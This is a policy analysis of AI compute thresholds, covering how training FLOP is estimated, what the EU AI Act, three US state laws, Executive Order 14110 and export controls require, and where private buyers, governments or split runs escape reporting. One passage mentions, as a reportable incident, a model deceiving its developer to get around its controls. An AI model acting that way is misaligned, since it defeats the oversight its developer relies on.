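# Limits of compute thresholds: how states and wealthy individuals can acquire training compute outside reporting rules

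## What compute thresholds are and what a reporting rule can see

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which the law imposes extra duties. These duties fall on anyone who trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than that amount or, under some rules, anyone who owns or rents out more than a given capacity of chips. The most common duty is to report to a government. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission if training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Such rules assume that someone with a duty to report a large training run will know about it. That assumption fails for some of the ways that states, companies and wealthy individuals can obtain computation.

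### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers perform on numbers with fractional parts. During training, a language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the standard estimate:

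C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Computing a prediction takes about two, and working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed count that includes the extra computation for long texts comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% more. For models that activate only part of their network for each token, N includes only the active parameters.

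The same total can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the duration of the run and the share of peak speed achieved in practice. That share, called utilisation, is usually between 20% and 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods generally agree to within a factor of two. They prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because developers guard chip counts and running times less closely than a model's design and training data.

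Experts disagree about which operations to count in the total. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. They found that later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters, and cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training. They leave out abandoned experiments, so the compute a developer uses overall can be much larger than the figure a threshold applies to.

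### Total operations and chip capacity

FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. A slow cluster can therefore cross a training threshold if it runs for long enough, while the owner of a fast cluster may never train anything on it. Some rules set thresholds for training compute and others for computing capacity, and comparing the two requires knowing how long the hardware runs.

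Because chips differ in speed, analysts often state capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, the research group Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

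US export controls use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Because a chip typically doubles its speed when the bit length halves, its TPP is about the same at either length. The A100, with 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, has a TPP of 4,992. The H100 has about 15,800, according to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, adopted TPP in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after companies had pointed out that there were several ways to calculate the previous unit. That rule set the main control level at 4,800, just below the A100's TPP.

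### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators want to identify a potentially dangerous model before its release, but most measures of danger become available too late. Nobody can test a model's abilities or count its users before it exists. A developer can estimate training compute from its plans, and Heim and Koessler add that a third party such as a cloud provider can check the figure without learning how the model works. Training cost rises with compute, so a threshold places the burden on well-funded developers and spares most universities and small firms. Large runs also need specialised hardware in quantities that relatively few actors possess, which limits how many actors a government has to monitor.

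The case also depends on a link between compute and capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, a relationship known as a scaling law. Particular abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

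The link between training compute and capability has also weakened. The same article cites research finding that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could reach a given level of ability with a sixteenth of the original compute. Techniques applied after pre-training can add as much capability as a five-fold to twenty-fold increase in training compute, and a developer can improve results by using more compute each time the model answers. Small specialised models are a separate problem. Researchers who reversed the purpose of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, obtained tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours.

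The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued from such trends that thresholds oversimplify the problem and may fail to reduce real risks. Erben and colleagues reply that the AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold, and that the threshold works best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who simply trains with less compute will generally get a weaker model. This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are easy to avoid at any one time, but it doesn't address the objection about progress over several years, which they concede.

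Proponents therefore give the threshold a limited role. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter", and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats it as a trigger for further scrutiny. Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer reports it, the model is tested, and the results should determine what safeguards it needs. On this view, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold loses some time and money, but a dangerous model whose training nobody reports may get none of the later checks, so the runs a filter misses deserve more attention than those it flags by mistake.

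### Four ways a government can learn of a run

The developer is the best-informed source on a training run's compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer has a rough parameter count and knows its maximum available compute 3 to 12 months before training, and has a high-confidence estimate in the last two weeks. They would require notification at that later point. However, a developer may understate its compute or report nothing, and a regulator needs a declared figure to compare with the hardware used. Even then, the comparison exposes only gross errors, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

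Cloud providers, which rent out computing, hold billing and performance records that show how many chips a customer had, how they were connected and for how long. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network over several weeks are good evidence of a large training run. The records give an upper bound on the run's size, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. Getting access to these records is harder than solving the technical problems, because providers owe their customers confidentiality and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where an EU regulator cannot easily reach them.

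A chip seller knows who bought its chips and how many, often long before any training starts, but doesn't reliably know what the buyer will do with them. The government learns of the sale only if the law requires a licence or disclosure. After a resale, the seller's records of who owns the chips may be wrong.

The last source is physical evidence, since large clusters need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's AI chips require over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. Erben and colleagues list satellite images, remote sensing and energy tracking among the ways to find an undeclared cluster. Such evidence can reveal that a cluster exists and suggest its size, but it rarely identifies the customer and does not readily distinguish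 training from running finished models.

Each way of acquiring compute removes or weakens some of these sources.

| Route | Developer's report | Cloud provider's report | Chip sale | Physical signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private buyer owns the hardware | Only if the law covers the buyer | None, as there is no provider | Known to the seller; known to the government only under a licence or disclosure duty | Present at large sites |
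| Government trains on its own machines | Unlikely to reach another government | None | Absent from foreign records if the chips are domestic | Present, though a state can restrict access |
| Developer rents chips in another country | Depends on the law's reach abroad | Depends on the law where the provider operates | Names the data centre's owner | Show the building, not the tenant |
| Buyer obtains diverted chips | Unlikely | None, unless someone rents the chips out | Names the declared buyer | Present if the chips end up in one large cluster |
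| Developer divides a run among providers or sites | Duty still applies to the whole run | Each provider knows only its part | Unchanged | Each site looks smaller |

Only the developer's report describes the training run itself. Officials have to infer the run from the other three sources, which cover chips. Most of the routes for acquiring compute outside the rules still leave physical signs, but these are the least specific evidence.

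### Non-coverage, evasion and licences

If a government receives no report of a large training run, either nobody had a duty to report it (lawful non-coverage) or somebody had that duty and broke it (evasion).

After the first US chip controls of October 2022, BIS learned that some chips outside the limits were nearly as capable of training AI models as the restricted ones. It also saw that a buyer could match restricted chips by combining a larger number of smaller ones. These purchases broke no rule because the chips needed no licence. BIS responded in 2023 by adding a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's TPP to its physical area.

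The same facts can fall into both categories. Suppose a developer subject to the AI Act splits a training run among three cloud providers, and a separate rule requires providers to report only customers who use more than a certain amount of compute. If each part of the run is below that amount, the providers have no duty to report. But the developer's own duty covers the whole run, so failing to report it would be evasion.

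Sometimes the parties dispute which category applies. In November 2026 the US government extended its chip controls to remote access, meaning the use of a data centre's chips from another country. BIS (2026) presented the change as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule also makes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals of this kind, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls those claims contestable. The rule filled a gap if the earlier rentals were lawful, but if they were not, the companies involved may face penalties for them.

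Non-coverage and evasion also call for different remedies. Inspectors cannot enforce a duty that does not exist, so addressing non-coverage means changing the law. Evasion calls for detection and penalties, and a broader reporting duty may do little to restrain someone who has already ignored a narrow one.

A second distinction is between reporting rules, which let an activity go ahead but require that the government be told about it, and licensing rules, which require permission first. Licensing rules also give the government information, because applicants must disclose it to get approval. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. Applicants must describe how the buyer screens its customers and list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and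 Iran.

Some rules combine licensing with reporting. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to five additional countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters if the exporter files a report. The 2023 rule let exporters send some less powerful chips to China without a licence if they notified BIS beforehand.

Export licences apply to chips that cross borders and do not measure how much training is done on them. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access control applies when a data centre provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. That is the capacity of about 760 H100s, which would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.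 A US company that buys 100,000 H100s for use in the United States needs no export licence.

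## Reading a rule: who must report and who need not

To learn about training on its own territory, a government needs a reporting rule. The main rules in Europe and the United States use similar thresholds, but they differ in whom they oblige and what they ask for. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. What quantity triggers the duty, and which operations count towards it?
2. Who has to report: the developer, the cloud provider or the owner of the hardware?
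3. Which territory or market does the rule reach?
4. Who is exempt?
5. When is the report due, and what must it contain?

The threshold is the easiest part of a rule to look up, but the answer to any of the other questions can mean that a training run far above it need not be reported.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a model acquires that status if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took more than that to train, but less than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that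 American lawmakers have preferred.

A provider can contest the presumption by sending arguments against the classification with its notification, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online guide to the procedure. It may also ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new evidence. It must notify the Commission in any case and include the information needed to show that the model met the condition, which for a model that crosses the threshold means evidence of its training compute.

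The Act defines a provider as any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model (text as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). A billionaire acting alone or a government ministry can therefore be a provider.

The condition that a model be placed on the market excludes much more. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act regulates only models that have reached this point, not those still used for research, development or prototyping. Recital 97 of the Act narrows this exclusion somewhat, because a model also counts as placed on the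 market when its developer builds it into a product offered in the EU. Purely internal use still doesn't count if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. An investment firm that trained a model with ten times the threshold compute and used it only to trade with its own money would probably not have to notify the Commission.

This condition fits awkwardly with the deadline. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains this timing by noting that developers have to allocate compute before training starts. Notice can therefore fall due well before release. But a developer with no plan to offer its model in the EU doesn't clearly meet the definition of a provider, and may never meet it. The early deadline suits large companies that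 sell every model worldwide, but it does little about a developer that hasn't decided whether to release anything.

Providers outside the EU have the same duties. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that they must also appoint a representative in the EU before they place a model on the market. The representative checks compliance, holds the documentation and deals with the authorities. This gives the Commission a contact inside the EU, but only for developers that choose to enter the market. The Commission can also designate a model that the provider never reported, if it learns of the model another way.

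Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body is responsible. A company that sells one general-purpose model to both an army and the public still has to notify the Commission about it, because its use isn't exclusively military. A defence ministry that trains a model for its own forces doesn't have to notify the Commission, and it would have no duty even without the exclusion, since it places nothing on the market.

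### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and the three laws share most of their definitions. California's law is SB 53 (AGORA database, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's is the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced almost all of the original text. Illinois's law is SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

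All three apply to a "frontier developer", a person who trains or starts to train a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks, so a narrow model for drug discovery is not covered, however much compute it takes. The count is slightly wider than the EU's because the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. It also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, although experts disagree about whether to count them.

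The rules are less clear about someone who adapts another developer's model. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute. That wording suggests that a person who downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it with little compute isn't a frontier developer. Illinois's definition omits those words and can be read in more than one way.

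None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the state that it has begun or finished a training run. Compute determines who is a frontier developer, but the duties arise from events such as releasing a model or discovering a safety incident. Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report must include the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, but it doesn't have to include training compute. By contrast, a notification under the AI Act has to demonstrate that the model met the condition.

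The laws call release "deployment" and define it as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A developer that keeps a model for itself has not deployed it, and neither has one that shares it with outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it.

The three texts differ on territory. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, and SB 315 mentions activity in Illinois only in its section on ownership disclosure. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads all three as reaching any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in effect means every major developer in the world. That reading is plausible for public models, but it doesn't settle whether the laws cover a model that somebody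 trains in another state and never offers to anyone.

New York also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI. California has no such exemption for academic institutions, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes.

### Duties that depend on revenue

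Each law places most of its duties on "large" frontier developers. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | Every frontier developer | At or before a model's release |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
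| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | At all times |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Every frontier developer in California and Illinois | At all times |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Now in California, from 2027 in New York and from 2028 in Illinois |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another schedule |
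| File a statement naming major owners | Large developers in New York and Illinois | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
| Pay for an independent audit | Large developers in Illinois | Every year from 2028 |

The main fines also depend on revenue, because they apply only to large frontier developers. Each state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later ones. A smaller developer that conceals a safety incident breaks the law but does not risk a fine under it. The main exception is California's protection for employees. A worker responsible for safety who suffers retaliation can sue any frontier developer and may recover attorney's fees.

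California's legislators made this choice knowingly. In their findings, they refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and concede that such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The argument is reasonable for a small company with a small model, but much weaker for a developer that has already used 10²⁶ operations, because a run of that size requires great resources. A developer with a rich backer can have those resources without any customers, so its revenue may not reflect them.

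New York's original law used a better test for this purpose. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it defined a large developer as a person who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such training. Someone who spent that much of a private fortune on training a frontier model would have met the test even with no revenue. The 2026 amendment replaced it with California's revenue test. This gave companies operating in both states a common definition, but developers that spend heavily and earn little no longer count as large. The old threshold is also useful for judging the size of the fines, since a first fine of $1 million is 1% of it.

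The revenue test also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning any person who controls the developer, is under its control or has the same controller. If the owner of a retail chain with $10 billion in annual sales sets up an AI laboratory that trains a frontier model, the laboratory counts as large because the same person controls both businesses. An investor who controls no operating business might instead sell $2 billion of shares and spend the money on a laboratory without customers. The investor is an affiliate of the laboratory, but none of the three laws defines "annual gross revenues" for an individual, and the proceeds of selling investments aren't revenue in the usual business sense. Capital that a start-up raises from its shareholders isn't revenue either. Even if the two laboratories trained identical models, only the retailer's would clearly have to publish a safety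 framework.

The test also uses the previous year's sales, so a company whose sales first pass $500 million in 2027 counts as large only from 2028, by which time it may have trained several frontier models.

The investor's laboratory has to publish the short transparency report if it releases its model. If it keeps the model private, it has to report to the state only after a critical safety incident. Most kinds of incident involve actual death, injury or other serious harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside any test designed to provoke this, and so materially increases catastrophic risk. The state would therefore usually learn of a private model only after it had done harm.

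The ownership statements in New York and Illinois would be the most useful documents for an official trying to identify a private backer. A privately held developer has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. A developer that fails to file has to pay $1,000 a day. But only large developers have to file, so an investor whose laboratory has little revenue would not appear in the register.

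New York could change some of this without new legislation, since the office that administers the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting requirements, which might include compute figures. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who meets each definition. They often cannot now, because a private company need not publish its revenue and the developer of an unreleased model need not publish its compute. The number of developers affected may also grow. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

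### Whether a government is a "person"

New York and Illinois define a person as an individual, a company, a partnership or one of several other private bodies, "or any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". Both laws therefore exclude government agencies, whether state, federal or foreign. The words "acting in concert" also let either state treat several backers who pool their money and chips as one developer.

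It is less clear whether state-owned companies must report. The definition lists companies and corporations without saying who must own them, so that wording alone would cover a foreign government's AI company. But the phrase "any other nongovernmental organization" implies that everything before it in the list is nongovernmental too. A court could decide either way, and its decision may depend largely on whether the company operates as a business or as part of a ministry.

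SB 53 doesn't define the word, so the status of a public agency depends on general principles of California law. All three laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A company that trains a model for a US agency remains a frontier developer in California, but its contract might override particular duties.

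Unlike New York's law, the EU's AI Act names public authorities among possible providers. In practice the difference is small for a government that trains a model for its own use. Both laws exclude it, New York's because it is a government and the AI Act because it places nothing on the market.

### The federal order and the cloud proposal

The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. The three state laws have no similar provision for biological models.

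The order also imposed two reporting duties that the state laws didn't adopt when they later borrowed its main threshold. Companies had to report planned and continuing training, so the government could learn of a run before it ended. Anyone who acquired a large enough computing cluster also had to report it, and the order explicitly included individuals as well as companies. A private buyer would therefore have had to report a cluster even before training anything on it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

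In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Its main provisions would have required US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The first requirement came from Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, and the second from Executive Order 14110.

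The proposed text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would require a provider to find out, before opening an account, whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If they were all US persons, the rule would require nothing more. Otherwise the provider would have to verify the customer's identity and record its address, source of payment and internet addresses, among other details. The definition of a US person included anyone located in the United States, so these further requirements would not have applied to Americans or to foreign nationals who rented chips while living there.

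The provider would have had 15 days to file a report on a reportable training run. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the finished model from theft. Providers would have had to impose the same duty on foreign resellers of their services and pass on the resellers' reports. A US company that invested in a foreign developer partly through cloud credits would have had to report once it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits for a qualifying model. If a US company trained a model for a foreign client on machines in a building owned by someone else, the company, not the building's owner, would have had to report.

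The penalties were much larger than those in the state laws. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A provider that failed to report a $100 million rental could have faced a penalty of $200 million.

The proposal was still not law in March 2025, when AGORA collected its copy. By then it had also lost part of its legal basis, because Executive Order 14110, which called for reports on training runs, had been revoked. The instruction to identify foreign customers came from the older order, which the revocation did not affect. A proposed rule binds nobody until the agency issues a final version, so an analyst should not count it as a source of reports. The November 2026 remote-access rule covers some foreign customers through export licensing instead.

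Cloud companies had opposed the proposal from the start. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud providers, data centres and web hosts, told Commerce that the duty to report training runs relied on an "unworkable standard". The proposal covered models that could aid malicious cyber activity but set no compute threshold, and Commerce intended to publish the technical conditions later. The coalition argued that almost any model could help a criminal in some way, even by generating phone numbers to dial, so until Commerce published the conditions, a provider would have to report every foreign customer who trained any model.

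The coalition also argued that providers can't monitor what customers run on their servers and don't employ people who could judge whether a model met the conditions, so they would have to rely on what customers told them. It asked Commerce to acknowledge this by letting providers meet their duty with a certification from the customer.

The complaint about the missing definition was sound, but Commerce could have resolved most of it by specifying a number, as Executive Order 14110 had done. The complaint about visibility is less persuasive for very large runs, which leave a clear trace in billing records. A duty based on rented capacity would not require a provider to inspect its customers' software. Customer certifications would make compliance easier but would remove the rule's main benefit, because the government would again depend on the developer's own account of the run.

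The dispute over cost also depends on how many customers the rule would cover. Commerce estimated that an identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a survey of banks in which a single customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. It also noted that Commerce's low estimate was 25 affected providers, while the closest census category contained more than 17,000 firms. A bank-style review would be absurd for someone renting space for a blog, but a minor expense for a customer renting enough chips to train a frontier model. A rule limited to customers of the second kind would also affect far fewer providers.

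### Coverage by type of actor

The table below applies each rule to a training run above its threshold. The listed company is American, with American owners and revenue above $500 million, and the private individual controls no business of that size. "Domestic government" means an EU member state in the first row and a US public agency in the others.

| Rule | Listed company | Private individual | Domestic government | Foreign government |
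|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must notify the Commission if it places the model on the EU market | Same duty; none if the model stays private | Same duty if it places the model on the market; none for exclusively military use | Same as for a member state |
| California SB 53 | All duties, but no notice of the run itself | Transparency report on release, and incident reports; no fine under the law for failing to file | Unclear, as the law does not define "person" | Unclear, for the same reason |
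| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | All duties if the model has a link to the state; no notice of the run itself | As in California, if the model has a link to the state | None | None for agencies; unclear for state-owned companies |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | All duties, with the framework and audit from 2028; no notice of the run itself | As in California | None | None for agencies; unclear for state-owned companies |
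| Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | Had to report planned and continuing training | Had to report a large cluster | Not named | Visible mainly through reports from US cloud providers, had Commerce adopted its proposal |
| 2024 cloud proposal, not adopted as of March 2025 | No report | No report on a US person; the provider would report a foreign one | No report | The provider would probably report a run on rented US services |

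## Turning a threshold into chips, money and power

The importance of a gap in one of these rules depends on who could train a model above the threshold. That is hard to judge from a figure such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP alone, but an analyst can convert the figure into chips, and then into money and electricity.

### From operations to chips

The hardware method of estimating training compute, turned around, gives the number of chips a run needs:

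n = C / (p × u × t)

Here C is training compute, p is the peak speed of one chip, u is utilisation and t is the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation it performs about 396 trillion, so 10²⁶ operations would take one chip 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 70 million hours. Finishing in 90 days, or 2,160 hours, would therefore take about 32,500 chips. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take 7 million chip-hours, or 3,250 chips for 90 days.

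The larger run needs 32,500 chips, about twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. That is only about 0.2% of the world's supply, based on Epoch AI's 2026 count of 15 million H100-equivalents.

### Renting, buying and powering the chips

The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes an index of what customers pay to rent an H100. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the index stood at $2.80 per chip-hour in March 2026, down from $6.62 in the second half of 2023. At $2.80, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $197 million and a run of 10²⁵ about $20 million. These figures cover only the run itself, not staff, data or failed experiments.

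Customers who commit for longer pay less per hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of almost 40%. At $2.35, the larger run costs $165 million if the developer can spread it over the full year, using 8,000 chips. A developer who needs 32,500 chips for 90 days would owe about $670 million, because the contract charges for the whole year. By February 2026 developers had little alternative to a contract, because on-demand H100s had sold out.

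Reports from late November 2026 differ on chip rental prices. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that they had risen over the year while the price of AI output had plunged. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in the preceding weeks. Both can be right, since a price can fall for a few weeks and still end the year higher. Even if rental prices returned to the low of $1.70, the larger run would still cost $119 million.

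Buying costs more at the start. IntuitionLabs (2026), which compiles other firms' price guides, lists an H100 at $25,000 to $31,000 in August 2026 and a server with eight of them at $250,000 to $320,000. At those prices, 32,500 chips would cost $0.8 billion to $1.0 billion, or $1.0 billion to $1.3 billion if bought in about 4,060 servers. If we assume that networking and storage add a quarter to the server price, the whole cluster would cost $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion, excluding the building. Buying a server costs about as much as renting its chips for 15 to 20 months, so renting makes more sense for a single run, while owning may save money over several years of training.

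An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable planning figure. The larger run then needs about 46 megawatts and the smaller one 4.6. Over 90 days, the larger run would use about 98 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about $8 million at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. That is a small fraction of the cost of the chips. For most developers, the difficulty is finding a site with a large enough grid connection.

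Newer chips lower all of these figures. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and draws about 1,000 watts. SemiAnalysis put its rental price at $3.68 an hour in April 2026. It is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 for 1.3 times the rent.

| | H100, 10²⁵ FLOP | H100, 10²⁶ FLOP | B200, 10²⁵ FLOP | B200, 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 7 million | 70 million | 3.1 million | 31 million |
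| Chips for a 90-day run | 3,250 | 32,500 | 1,430 | 14,300 |
| Rental at the spring 2026 index | $20 million | $197 million | $11 million | $114 million |
| Purchase of the chips alone | $81–101 million | $0.8–1.0 billion | $43–71 million | $0.4–0.7 billion |
| Power for the whole site | 4.6 MW | 46 MW | 2.9 MW | 29 MW |

The B200 purchase prices use IntuitionLabs' range of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. All the columns assume 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic.

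### How the assumptions change the result

Utilisation, duration and number format each change the number of chips needed by a factor of two or more. The next table varies them one at a time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s.

| Change from the 90-day run at 40% utilisation in 16-bit format | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,500 | 70 million |
| Utilisation of 20% | 65,000 | 140 million |
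| Utilisation of 60% | 21,700 | 47 million |
| Run of 30 days | 97,500 | 70 million |
| Run of one year | 8,000 | 70 million |
| 8-bit format | 16,250 | 35 million |

A longer run needs fewer chips but costs the same to rent. The number of chips varies widely when duration, utilisation and number format all change together. A 30-day run at 20% utilisation in 16-bit format needs 195,000 H100s, while a one-year run at 60% utilisation in 8-bit format needs about 2,700.

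Training thresholds count operations without regard to bit length, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. An H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so a developer who switches to 8-bit arithmetic can reach 10²⁶ operations for about half the money. The real saving is usually smaller, because parts of the calculation still need longer numbers and utilisation tends to fall. Total processing performance, the measure used in export controls, avoids this problem by accounting for bit length.

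Manufacturers' brochures are another source of error. One of the H100 speeds that Nvidia advertises, 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, assumes that half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. Ordinary training doesn't have that pattern, so an analyst who uses this figure will underestimate the number of chips needed by half.

### Testing the cluster condition in Executive Order 14110

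Training for longer on a smaller cluster was also a way around Executive Order 14110's provision on foreign customers of US cloud providers. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the provision covered a model only if it required more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations and the customer trained it on a cluster with a "theoretical maximum compute capacity" of at least 10²⁰ operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). The cluster's machines also had to be in a single data centre, on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

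The 32,500 H100s in the example have a combined peak speed of 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about a third of the capacity required by the cluster condition. A foreign customer could have rented them for 90 days and trained a model using 10²⁶ FLOP, and the provider would not have had to report it.

Using a different chip does not change this result. Multiplying both sides of the earlier formula by the speed of one chip gives the peak speed of the whole cluster:

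n × p = C / (u × t)

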